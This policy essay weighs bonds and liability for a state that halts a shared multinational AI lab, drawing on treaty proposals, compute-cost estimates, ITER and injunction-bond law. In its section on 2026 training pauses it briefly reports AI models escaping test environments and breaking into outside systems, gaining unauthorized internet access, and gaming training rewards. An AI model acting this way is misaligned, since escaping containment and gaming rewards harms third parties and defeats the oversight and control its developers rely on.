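# Bonds and cost-bearing for states that halt a shared AI lab

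## Shared AI labs and the right to halt them

A shared frontier AI lab is a laboratory that several states jointly fund, own and oversee to develop the most capable AI systems of the time. This work takes very large numbers of specialized chips running for weeks or months. No such lab exists. Private companies build today's frontier models, and governments deal with them as customers or regulators. Proposals for a shared lab differ on who should join and how members should vote, but all of them need some rule for stopping the work. If one member can stop it before the others agree, the rules must also settle who bears the loss when the others later conclude that the stop was unnecessary.

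Interest in shared AI labs has come as much from worries about access as from worries about safety. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", states that fear dependence on two dominant AI blocs, and cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus as precedents. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) starts from an episode in June 2026, when European organizations gained and then lost access to a model with frontier cybersecurity capability. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* says the shutdown of another model, Fable 5, showed that Washington can switch off the most powerful systems overnight. One government thus already holds something like a power to halt AI that others rely on, and a shared lab would spread that power among its members.

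### Intelsat for AGI

The most concrete design is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought models its plan on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network, and includes a draft treaty in plain English. It published the plan as work in progress and describes the specifics as almost certainly wrong in places. They are still useful because a power to halt the lab is hard to discuss without specific voting rules, shares and shutdown switches.

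Nine founding states would set up the lab. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) matter to the supply of advanced chips. Other states, including China, could join later, and companies could buy in. Members would invest, take profits in proportion, and agree not to carry out very large training runs of their own without the project's approval. The draft sets that limit at 10^27 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps engineers count to measure the size of a training run. This promise makes any halt more damaging to members, because those that have given up frontier training elsewhere would lose all their frontier work when the shared lab stops.

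Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52 percent, and the other eight founders 15 percent between them, or just under 2 percent each on average. Forethought's proposal reserves 10 percent for countries in good standing, roughly those that refrain from frontier training of their own and from attacks on members, and offers the remaining 23 percent to later investors. A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model and when to release its weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained system), need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which means six of the nine. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that if other states have real influence over only a few decisions and Washington runs the lab day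 to day, the United States is more likely to accept the plan and bureaucracy is less likely to slow it.

The separate requirement that six founders consent could be the only check on the United States. Companies may buy equity but may not vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent and their shares were then excluded from the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, enough to reach two thirds without any ally. Forethought gives no rule for this case. The draft treaty omits the founder requirement and requires only two thirds of the votes.

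Neither of Forethought's two lists of major decisions includes a halt to training. With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could order or refuse one, subject to a safety policy that members would adopt by a two-thirds vote. Other members have more influence over deployment, which more than a third of the votes can block. They might also refuse to unlock the model. If the technology allows, the lab would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part. Decryption would need the consent of six founders, so four could block it. A founder with 2 percent of the votes could not use any of these routes alone.

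Half of the lab's computing power would sit in the United States and half in other founding states, and the leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches that shut the data centers down. Forethought wants the switches as a guard against American defection, for example if the United States took full control of the data centers once the lab had built AGI. It does not specify whether one leader could trigger a switch alone, whether one switch would stop a single site or all of them, or who could turn the machines back on, and the draft treaty has no clause on the switches. The switches could also stop an ordinary training run, so on the most natural reading, a small founder worried about a dangerous model could halt training without first persuading the other members.

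The question of payment arises when one member of a shared AI lab orders a halt, meaning a stop to training or deployment, before the other members have agreed. A review body, such as a panel or council, then decides whether the halt was justified under the treaty's standard and upholds it if so.

### Who may halt in other designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. The consortium would abort any training run that showed signs of dangerous capabilities. It would also stop building whenever it could not prove its systems safe, and wait for new evidence before starting again. The burden of proof would therefore rest on those who want to continue. However, the plan includes no right for individual members to halt work, and no voting rule for deciding when the proof is good enough.

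*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes regulating training runs instead of setting up a shared lab. Its draft agreement bans training above 10^24 operations and supervises runs between 10^22 and 10^24 through a technical body and an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. Inspectors from both countries must approve each supervised run in writing, so either state can stop a run before it begins by withholding approval. The technical body can order a pause during a run if monitoring turns up worrying behavior. But each Council member may veto the technical body's decisions, so it seems that one state could lift a pause on its own.

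Two further provisions come close to allowing action first and review later. The head of the technical body may tighten the computing limits at once where delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A state with credible evidence of a forbidden project may also take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. The Council reviews each one. If it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It is unclear how this would work against either of the two powers on the Council, because it takes its active decisions by consensus.

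The right to halt a lab could also belong to a minority of states acting together, a middle position between a halt by one state and a collective vote. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence in which states answer a rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage. One extension of that idea would put most frontier chips under an international organization and let a minority of member states, perhaps thirty percent, switch them off against the organization's wishes. The low threshold makes it hard for a coalition to shield a dangerous project, and requiring several states makes it harder for one of them to abuse the power. The scheme still leaves a single state the option of an armed attack on the data centers in extreme cases. A state that cannot halt a lab peacefully may still be able to use force, which is one reason to want a lawful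 halt that a single member can afford.

None of these designs makes a halting member pay for a rejected halt. Forethought's note and draft treaty include no such rule, and Hausenloy and colleagues do not raise the subject. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the articles on disputes and Protective Actions provide for sanctions but not compensation. Recent public initiatives are at an earlier stage. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders asked United Nations members in September 2026 to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined thresholds. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies said in a statement that the tools for coordinating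 a slowdown do not yet exist.

The nearest suggestion is a reader's comment in an online forum on *A Narrow Path*, a plan for a roughly twenty-year ban on superintelligence. The commenter worried that AI developers and computing providers would be slow to use a kill switch because they would lose money by it. He or she suggested giving the switch to the regulator instead, and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. The brief comment doesn't define "needlessly", specify a court or limit the damages, and it concerns companies and a regulator rather than states with a common lab. It does illustrate the difficulty, since liability for damages would give the regulator a financial reason to hesitate, which moving the switch was meant to avoid.

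### Two errors

A halt power can go wrong in two ways. A member may halt work that was safe to continue, or nobody may order a halt that was needed. A needless halt wastes time and money, including the idle-compute cost, which is the value lost while chips already paid for sit unused. The sums could be large, since Forethought expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Failing to order a necessary halt could let a dangerous system escape control, perhaps irreversibly.

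Members may not always be right to err on the side of halting, because a needless halt uses up part of the lab's lead over outsiders. One of Forethought's arguments for a joint project is that a comfortable lead gives it time to go slowly at the critical moments, when even a few months could be very valuable. If less careful developers outside the lab catch up during a needless halt, the halt reduces safety and also costs money.

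The number of members who must agree to a halt largely determines whether needless halts or missed dangers are more common. Suppose, for illustration, that each of nine founders has a 5 percent chance in a given year of wrongly thinking the lab's work dangerous and a 50 percent chance of recognizing a real danger, and that they judge independently and act on what they think. If any one of them can halt the lab, the chance of at least one needless halt in the year is 1 − 0.95^9, or about 37 percent, while the chance that all nine miss a real danger is 0.5^9, or about 0.2 percent. If a halt needs six founders, the chance of a needless halt falls to roughly one in a million, but the founders fail to stop a real danger about 75 percent of the time. Actual members would see much of the same evidence and talk to each other, so they would tend to make the same errors, and the difference between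 the two rules would be smaller but in the same direction.

These figures assume honest members, but some halts may be dishonest. A halt is sincere if the member fears real danger, and pretextual if it wants something else, such as time for its own companies to catch up or a concession in another negotiation. A sincere halt can still be needless, and a pretextual one can happen to stop a real danger. Charging for rejected halts is meant to discourage false alarms and pretexts while keeping members as watchful as they are under a one-member rule. The main dispute is whether it can do this without also discouraging sincere warnings.

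### Four payment rules

Without a special rule, the lab's owners bear the loss from a halt in proportion to their stakes. A member's stake is its share of the lab's costs and benefits. Under Forethought's figures, a typical small founder that halted the lab would bear about 2 percent of the cost, and the United States would bear 52 percent. Companies and non-member countries that hold equity in the lab would also bear part of the cost, although they have no access to a switch to halt it.

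The first payment rule keeps this arrangement, so all members share the losses whatever the review body decides. The second requires the halting member to put up money in advance as a bond. It gets the bond back if the review body upholds the halt, and otherwise loses some or all of it. Courts use a similar device when one party wants another's activity stopped before trial. Some courts instead ask for an undertaking in damages, a promise to pay for the harm if the order proves unjustified, often with no fixed ceiling. Under the third rule, full liability, a member whose halt is rejected pays the whole loss. In its plainest form this is strict liability, which means the member must pay even if it acted reasonably on what it knew. Under the fourth rule, a member pays more than its ordinary share only if it abuses the right to halt, not if it makes an honest mistake.

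If a member with a 2 percent stake orders a halt that costs the lab 100 units, and a bond of 10 units goes toward the loss, that member would bear the following amounts.

| Payment rule | Halt upheld | Sincere halt rejected | Pretextual halt rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Losses shared by all members | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Forfeitable bond of 10 | 2 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Full liability for the loss | 2 | 100 | 100 |
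| Payment only for abuse | 2 | 2 | up to 100 |

The 11.8 is the lost bond plus 2 percent of the remaining 90. The bond's size is a choice, and a large enough bond would come close to full liability. One practical difference is that the lab already holds the bond, whereas a government that owes damages after losing a bitter dispute may refuse to pay. The drawback is that a member must have the cash at hand when it sees the danger, and the same deposit is harder on a poorer state, because each additional dollar matters more to it.

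Only the fourth rule treats the two kinds of rejected halt differently. Applying it requires a finding about motive, and a government with an improper motive will rarely leave a record of it. The bond and full liability require only a verdict on the halt itself, which makes them easier to apply but also means that a frightened member pays the same amount as a dishonest one.

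## What a halt costs

A rule that charges members for rejected halts needs a figure for the loss. The natural starting point is the difference between what the lab has after a halt and what it would have had without one. This definition excludes much of the lab's spending, because it would have spent that money anyway.

Common-law courts generally make the same comparison when they award damages. A claimant has to prove its loss with reasonable certainty, show that the other side's act caused the loss, and subtract any expense it saved. It usually cannot recover losses it could reasonably have avoided. A review body created by treaty would not have to follow these rules but would probably borrow from them. The rules lead to very different results for chips, staff, restart work, revenue and a lost lead.

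### Chips, power and staff

The easiest loss to put a number on is the lost use of the chips. One rough estimate is their depreciation over the halt. The lab has the invoices, and its accountants already spread the purchase price over the years they expect the hardware to last, which gives a figure for each idle day. The halt doesn't cause this depreciation, since chips lose value with age whether or not they run, so the figure only approximates the value of the lost use. Another estimate is the rent for the same number of chips over the same period, which could be higher or lower depending on the market.

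A lab can avoid much of this loss by using the chips for other work. A halt to training need not stop the lab from running finished models for users (inference) or doing safety tests. A court would probably compensate the lab only for the hours when it had no reasonable alternative use for the chips.

Whether a halt costs anything depends on how the member stops the work. One of Forethought's kill switches would shut down every machine in the data center, while an order to stop one training run would leave them all available for other work. A member that expects to pay for a rejected halt would prefer to give the narrower order, but a small founder would have only the kill switch.

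Power is a smaller cost, and the lab avoids most of it when the machines are off. A data center that draws one gigawatt at USD 60 per megawatt-hour (both assumed) would spend about USD 1.4 million a day on electricity. The lab may still owe some of that during a halt if it has promised its supplier a minimum purchase.

Payroll and rent are also well documented, and the lab cannot stop paying either during a one-month halt. A payroll of USD 1 billion a year comes to USD 82 million over 30 days. How much of this the lab loses depends on what its staff do during the halt. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, gives two examples. In an effort that began in April 2026, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. In April it also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments,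 the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards for good results during training. The freeze lasted about a month, during which Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use as faulty, and the teams that owned them tested and repaired them.

Both show that staff can spend an interruption on work the lab needs, though neither was a halt to training. A court would be unlikely to award the wages of engineers who were busy fixing things. The lab could still make a claim about the delay to their usual projects.

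### Restart work

Labs save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can resume from the latest one. In February 2026, Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint of a model called Mythos Preview because the model had learned to game its rewards, losing three days of computing on that reinforcement learning run. An orderly halt should lose less, because the lab can save a checkpoint just before it stops. A sudden power loss at the data center could erase all progress since the last checkpoint, and engineers might also have to find and replace failed equipment.

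Restart costs are probably the strongest part of a damages claim, because they appear in job logs and timesheets and the lab would not have incurred them without the halt. They can be hard to separate from the cost of improvements the lab makes while it is stopped. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new safety monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors. OpenAI added this monitoring around the time of a pause, but it is a continuing expense of running models more safely. If a shared lab adopted something similar after a halt, the halting member would have a good argument for excluding that expense from the claim.

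### Delayed revenue and lost lead

A halt to training does not stop the sale of existing models. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stressed that the company's August 2026 measures were not a pause on all research, training or customer-facing products. The loss is the extra income a new model would have earned during the delay. Such delays are a normal result of caution, and in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) OpenAI accepts that its new safety requirements slow releases.

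The loss from a halt depends heavily on whether delaying a product's launch also delays the end of its sales. Suppose the lab expects a new model to earn USD 1 billion a month for a year, and a halt delays it by a month. If the whole year of sales moves back by a month, the lab loses only a month's interest on the money, about USD 50 million at 5 percent a year. If a rival's product will replace the model on a fixed date, the lab loses a full month of sales, or USD 1 billion less the cost of serving customers. Both sides could defend their figure, and courts tend to be sceptical of profit forecasts for products that nobody has yet sold.

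The lab also cannot claim both the full lost revenue and the cost of the idle chips. Earning that revenue would have used up the chips, so adding the two would count part of the loss twice.

A lost lead over outside rivals is even harder to price. The loss can be measured in time, since a 30-day halt takes up to a sixth of a six-month lead, or more if the restart is slow. But that month has no market price, and its value depends on what the rivals do and on whether the lab would have used its lead to be careful. Worry about losing a lead has already changed company policy. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, then rolled the promise back in February 2026. Its reasoning concerned a developer that pauses alone.

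The lab can reduce this loss by doing useful safety work during the halt, but can avoid it entirely only if its rivals stop too. A court would almost certainly refuse to put a sum on the loss. A bill limited to provable items would therefore omit the loss that matters most for safety and consist mostly of the cost of idle chips, which may matter little.

### A thirty-day bill

Suppose the lab owns USD 40 billion of hardware, which is not large by current standards. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that OpenAI had told investors in February to expect a compute bill of around USD 600 billion and had raised the figure to USD 856 billion by July. The lab's hardware would be less than 5 percent of the July figure, though a compute bill may also include rented machines and power.

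If the lab writes the hardware off in equal amounts over five years, it loses USD 8 billion a year, which is about USD 22 million a day or USD 660 million over 30 days. On the same schedule, hardware on the trillion-dollar scale that Forethought expects would lose about USD 550 million a day.

Writing off an equal amount each year is an accounting convenience. New chips are worth more than old ones. If the hardware instead loses 40 percent of its remaining value each year, its initial value of USD 40 billion falls by USD 16 billion in the first year and by about USD 2 billion in the fifth. A 30-day halt would then cost about USD 1.3 billion in the first year and USD 170 million in the fifth.

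This leaves room for the lab and the halting member to disagree about which month the lab has lost. The lab would point to a month of new chips. The member could reply that the lab will do the same work a month later, so it loses only the last month before it scraps the chips, when they are worth much less. That reply is correct about the chips but omits the harm from getting the result late, which should be counted under revenue and lead.

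The table uses the simple figure of USD 660 million and charges all of it to one member, as full liability would. The three members are hypothetical, and their budgets are round numbers.

| Halting member's annual budget | All chips idle: USD 660 million | Half the chips reassigned: USD 330 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Large: USD 7 trillion | 0.009% | 0.005% |
| Middle-sized: USD 500 billion | 0.13% | 0.07% |
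| Low-income: USD 5 billion | 13.2% | 6.6% |

The full bill equals about 50 minutes of government spending for the large member, half a day for the middle-sized one and 48 days for the low-income one. If all members shared the loss by stake, a low-income member with a 2 percent stake would pay USD 13 million, or 0.26 percent of its budget. Reassigning half the chips would reduce the bill by the same proportion for every member, but the low-income member would still owe more than three weeks of its spending unless the treaty scaled the charge to its means.

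The right-hand column also assumes that the reassigned chips do work as valuable as the halted training. If the new work is worth only 60 percent as much, the bill falls to about USD 460 million instead of USD 330 million. The other members may have little reason to look for better uses, because they control the chips and someone else is paying for the idle ones. A treaty could address this by refusing compensation for avoidable idleness. The review body would then need the lab's records to decide what the chips could have been doing, which is a technical question.

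### The 2026 training pauses

The closest real cases are the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer and autumn of 2026. At both companies, the owners chose what to stop and when to restart, so a halt ordered by one member of a shared lab could well be more disruptive.

OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July, when models under test escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. On July 20, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company temporarily shut down a service that its training depended on and restored it with tighter restrictions. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned run did not restart until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's August account describes "great cost and delays to frontier research"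 but gives no figures.

OpenAI published some figures on where its computing power went. Reinforcement learning compute fell sharply after July 20 while teams rebuilt their workflows. Over the next two and a half weeks, most of the reinforcement learning compute for Astra, its most capable new model, went to testing safety and security improvements. On August 7, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments because of evidence that it might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall.

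An 85 percent offset would cut the bill in the 30-day example from USD 660 million to about USD 100 million, if the replacement work were equally valuable. A shared lab might not manage this. The percentages imply that Astra was using only about a quarter of the chips in the sample when the new restrictions began, so there was plenty of other work to expand, and the total number of chips allocated fell by only about 2 percent. A lab that had put nearly all its chips into one giant run would have far less other work to move them to. The data also cover only reinforcement learning in a single week, and they count chips allocated, not the value of what the chips produced.

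OpenAI expects compute under new controls to move naturally into other research. If that research advances the same dangerous capabilities, the halt costs little but also achieves little. The member that ordered the halt could forbid that research too, but the halt would then cost more.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed 11 days later, on October 1. During the pause, the company strengthened its defenses and set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws. Business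 Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes the computing power used for such tests as vast but gives no figure.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones after its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. It also paused training in the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a system to detect and block escape attempts. Most of this training had resumed by August 31. Anthropic did not report the cost of the pause or say what it did with the chips in the meantime.

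| What the company stopped | For how long | Cost disclosed | Reuse of compute disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models for deployment | Two weeks | "Great cost", no sum | Most Astra-class training compute went to safety and security tests |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | No sum | Smaller runs continued |
| OpenAI: Astra work outside secure environments | From August 7, in stages | No sum | Other models took up about 85 percent in the first week |
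| OpenAI: frontier training and internal use | 11 days, to October 1 | No sum | Large-scale security testing, no figure |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, some longer | None | None |

Neither company had to justify a claim to anyone, so the missing sums are unsurprising. But OpenAI's breakdown shows that a lab can track its chips by model and by week. A shared lab could keep the same records and open them to the review body, which would make idle time much easier to prove or dispute.

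### Delay at ITER

States already share the cost of delay at ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. According to Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down, with caveats*, the European Union pays 45 percent, the United States, China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea pay 9 percent each, and any increase in cost is split the same way. On that formula, an extra EUR 5 billion would cost the European Union EUR 2.25 billion and each of the others EUR 450 million, regardless of which partner caused it.

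ITER's partners have had to split repeated cost increases. According to NEI Magazine, the project began with an estimate of EUR 5 billion and a plan for full fusion by 2023, and by 2011 the forecast had reached about EUR 16 billion. In 2016 its director announced a further delay of more than a decade and another EUR 4 billion in costs. A new plan in 2024 added about EUR 5 billion more. The total is still uncertain. AFP's *Nuclear fusion project faces delay over US budget cuts* (2017) put the budget at USD 26 billion, while BNN Bloomberg (2024) said only that it had passed USD 22 billion. One reason, according to IFPiLM's *ITER's new project baseline*, is that members contribute much of the machine as finished parts rather than money, which makes exact costing difficult.

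The extra cost per day of delay depends on which milestone is used. ITER's 2024 plan moved the first use of deuterium-tritium fuel, needed for full fusion, from 2035 to 2039. Spread over those four years, the extra EUR 5 billion comes to EUR 1.25 billion a year, or EUR 3.4 million a day. IFPiLM gives a three-year delay for bringing the magnets to full energy, which raises the figure to EUR 4.6 million a day. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* shows the start of operation moving from 2025 to 2034, a nine-year delay that lowers the figure to EUR 1.5 million a day.

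All three are well below the USD 22 million a day in the chip example, largely because a frontier lab's hardware is expensive and goes out of date within a few years. The ITER figures may also overstate what delay alone costs, because the 2024 plan changed the machine as well as the schedule, and the project had already been through a pandemic, a management overhaul and earlier construction delays. Estimating the part due to one 30-day stop would be close to guesswork. Courts face a similar problem when they set a bond before anyone knows how long an order will last.

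A member's share of the cost of a delay has to be measured against a plan, even when its contribution to the delay is visible, as it was when ITER's director warned in 2017 that US budget cuts could hold up the project. ITER calls this plan a baseline and defines it as a reference plan with an agreed scope, schedule and cost, against which the partners measure progress (ITER, 2024). A shared AI lab would need a baseline before any member ordered a halt. Otherwise, if a run was already a month behind, the lab's managers could charge the halting member for that month too.

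## Injunction bonds and liability for wrongful injunctions

Courts often have to decide whether one party can stop another's work before anyone knows who is right. A drug company that accuses a competitor of infringing its patent may not be able to wait years for a trial, so it asks a judge to block the competitor's product in the meantime. If the company loses at trial, the competitor has missed months or years of sales for no good reason, and somebody has to bear that loss.

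An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. A preliminary injunction lasts until the court decides the case, and a temporary restraining order is a quicker version that usually lasts no more than two weeks. Both resemble a halt, because the work stops first and the full review comes later. The main difference is that a judge considers the request before anything stops, whereas a member with a kill switch might be able to stop the lab without asking anyone.

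### Rule 65(c), step by step

In US federal courts, a party that wants a preliminary injunction (the applicant) must first persuade a judge to grant it. *Preliminary Injunctions and Environmental Litigation* (2026) lists four factors that judges consider: how likely the applicant is to win, whether it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, how the hardships on each side compare, and where the public interest lies. The first two matter most. The judge has to predict the outcome of the trial from limited evidence and a short hearing, and the trial may turn out differently.

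Under Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, a court may issue the order "only if" the applicant gives security "in an amount that the court considers proper" to cover the other side's costs and damages if the order proves wrongful. Most disputes about the rule arise because it requires security but leaves the amount to the court.

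The applicant usually buys a bond from an insurer, known as a surety, instead of handing over the whole sum, and pays a yearly premium of a small percentage of the amount (Crouch 2026, *The Risk of a Preliminary Answer*). The surety promises the court to pay up to the bond amount if the order proves wrongful, and then reclaims what it paid from the applicant. It loses money only if the applicant cannot pay, and it often wants collateral for large bonds.

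A surety could make a halt bond easier for a poorer state to provide. Robinson's *Preserving Preliminary Relief* quotes a 1974 article that put the premium at about USD 20 a year for each USD 1,000 of cover. At that rate, a bond for the full USD 660 million bill in the 30-day example would cost about USD 13 million a year. A surety might charge a poor state more or demand collateral that the state doesn't have, since suing a government for repayment is difficult.

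If the defendant wins the case, it can claim that the order was wrongful. The test, as summarized in LexPlug's *Nintendo of America, Inc. v. Lewis Galoob Toys, Inc. Case Brief*, is whether the defendant had the legal right to do what the order prohibited. An order can therefore be wrongful even if the judge acted sensibly on the evidence available at the time. (A treaty would need its own test for halts, which may not turn on legal rights at all.)

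A final judgment usually settles whether an injunction was wrongful, but an applicant can also settle it by dropping the suit. Chicago IP Litigation's *Court Awards Full TRO Bond to Wrongfully Enjoined Defendants* (2026) describes a case in which Langmi, a Chinese cosmetics company, sued a group of Amazon sellers, obtained a temporary restraining order and then dropped the suit. The court held that dropping it established that the order was wrongful. If the same rule applied to halts, a member that realized after a week that it had made a mistake would lose its bond by lifting the halt, so it might keep the lab idle and hope for a favorable ruling.

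To collect on the bond, the defendant can file a motion in the same court under Rule 65.1 instead of starting a new lawsuit. It must prove its losses and show that the order caused them. In *Nokia Corp. v. Interdigital Communications, Inc., et al* (2011, via Justia), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a wrongfully restrained party has a presumption in favor of recovery. InterDigital had claimed legal fees that it blamed on Nokia's injunction. According to the National Law Review, five other federal appeals courts follow similar rules, but the defendant must still prove causation.

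The presumption in favor of damages is hard to overcome. In *Coyne-Delany Co., Inc. v. Capital Development Board of the State of Illinois*, Posner (1983) considered when a trial judge may deny damages to a defendant harmed by an injunction. Good faith alone does not excuse the applicant, according to LexPlug's *Coyne-Delany Co. v. Capital Development Board*. A judge may consider the parties' resources, whether the defendant tried to limit its losses, and how the case ended. The judge may also consider a change in the law during the case, but such a change does not automatically excuse the applicant.

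### Why the bond is also the ceiling

A defendant normally recovers no more than the bond, even if its losses were far larger. In the Langmi case, the court awarded the sellers the full USD 10,000 bond and refused to award more for other losses or lawyers' fees. An equal split among the eight remaining defendants would give each USD 1,250.

The ceiling follows from the source of the right to payment. In *W.R. Grace v. Local Union 759* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court stated in a footnote that a party injured by an erroneous injunction has no claim for damages without a bond. The footnote does not mention a ceiling, but if the right to payment comes only from the bond, it cannot be larger than the bond. The footnote cites an earlier appeals decision, *Buddy Systems Inc v. Exer-Genie Inc*, which likewise states that courts may not infer a duty to compensate the victim of a wrongful interim order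 apart from the security itself.

W.R. Grace shows that the ceiling does not protect an applicant from every claim. The company had promised a union to respect seniority, then signed a conflicting agreement with the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The second agreement required it to keep the share of women in its workforce steady during layoffs. A trial court ruled that the second agreement prevailed, and an appeals court reversed more than two years later. Meanwhile, the company had laid off men whom the seniority rules protected. An arbitrator awarded them back pay, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award. The Court reasoned that the men's losses came from the company's breach of contract, not from the court order. The company had acted in good faith, but the arbitrator found no exception for that in the contract.

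A similar claim could arise at a shared lab. A member that has promised to supply chips or power, but withholds them during its own halt, might forfeit a bond for the halt and also owe damages for breaking the supply promise. If drafters want the bond to cap what a member can lose, they would have to write that cap into the treaty and apply it to these other promises too.

An applicant that acts in bad faith can owe more than the bond. LexPlug describes the limit in Coyne-Delany as applying "absent bad faith", and Crouch mentions a separate claim for malicious prosecution. US law thus combines two of the payment rules for halts, because an applicant that makes an honest mistake risks a known sum, while one that abuses the court's power risks more. The defendant has to prove bad faith only if it wants more than the bond.

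### Otsuka v. Hetero

A recent appeal tested whether a judge may waive the bond. Otsuka sells the drug Nuedexta, and Hetero had approval for a generic version. In July 2025, a federal judge in Delaware barred Hetero from launching the generic without requiring a bond from Otsuka. He called Hetero's financial risk "speculative at best" and worried that a multimillion-dollar bond would discourage people from going to court.

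The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, disagreed about the bond on July 1, 2026. In *Otsuka America Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Hetero Labs Limited* (Bryson, 2026), it applied the law of the Third Circuit, the regional appeals court that covers Delaware. Under that law, a judge may waive the bond if the defendant does not risk losing money. In noncommercial cases, the judge may weigh the defendant's possible loss against the hardship a bond would cause the applicant. There may also be an exception for suits that enforce important federal rights or public interests. None of these covers an order that stops a business from making money, so the court threw out the waiver and sent the case back for the judge to reconsider the bond.

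The decision leaves judges free to choose the amount. It also partly addresses the concern about cost, because under Delaware's local rules a party can claim reasonable bond premiums as court costs. The decision does not bind judges everywhere, and Crouch notes that appeals courts in other regions give trial judges much more freedom, including to set the bond at zero.

The three appeals judges agreed that Otsuka should have given security but disagreed about whether the injunction was right. The dispute was over whether to weigh the drug's two ingredients with or without the salts that carry them. Two judges thought Otsuka would probably win on this point, while the third thought the patent did not cover Hetero's product. Because experienced judges can disagree about who will win, the applicant's confidence is a poor reason to leave the defendant without protection.

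By the time of the ruling, Hetero had been off the market for more than eleven months, and the patent was due to expire six weeks later, on August 13. Bryson said the trial judge could consider the short time remaining, but did not address whether new security should cover the months already lost. A treaty that leaves the amount of a bond for later could cause the same problem, since a one-month halt might end before anyone had agreed on a figure.

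### England, Germany and the European Union

English courts usually ask the applicant for a promise, called an undertaking in damages, where US courts ask for a bond. The undertaking normally has no ceiling. A judge who doubts that the applicant could pay may ask for money or a guarantee to support it. After the case, the court decides whether to enforce the undertaking and, if so, calculates the loss.

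Section 945 of the German code of civil procedure requires a party that obtained an interim order to compensate the other side if the order proves to have been unjustified from the start. Liability is strict and applies without any promise or bond. The party seeking compensation must still prove its loss, and the court can reduce the award if that party was partly to blame.

European Union law has a separate provision for intellectual property. A 2004 directive requires that national courts be able to award "appropriate compensation" if an interim measure lapses or the court later finds no infringement. It leaves most of the details to those courts.

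| System | Ceiling | Fault needed? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Rule 65(c) | Normally the bond | No, though bad faith can remove the ceiling | A judge sets the amount beforehand and rules on recovery afterwards |
| English undertaking in damages | Usually none | No | A judge decides afterwards whether to enforce the promise, and for how much |
| German section 945 | None | No | A court hears a claim for damages afterwards |
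| EU directive on intellectual property | None fixed, but compensation must be "appropriate" | Not specified | National courts |

The American, English and German rules all make a private applicant pay for an honest mistake. A treaty that charged members only for abuse would be more lenient with them than these courts are with companies. The greater practical difference between the systems is whether the applicant knows in advance the most it could owe. With a bond of USD 50 million, the low-income member in the 30-day example could lose 1 percent of its annual budget plus its ordinary share of the remaining loss. Under an English undertaking or the German rule, it could owe the whole loss, about 13 percent of its annual budget.

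### The economic argument

The case for charging the applicant is that it will then take the other side's loss into account. A company that can block a competitor for free has reason to try even if it expects to lose at trial, because it keeps the sales it makes in the meantime. If it must compensate the competitor for its loss, it will seek an injunction only when it thinks its chance of winning is good enough. Crouch expects a plaintiff with real money behind its forecast to "think harder" before going to court with a weak record.

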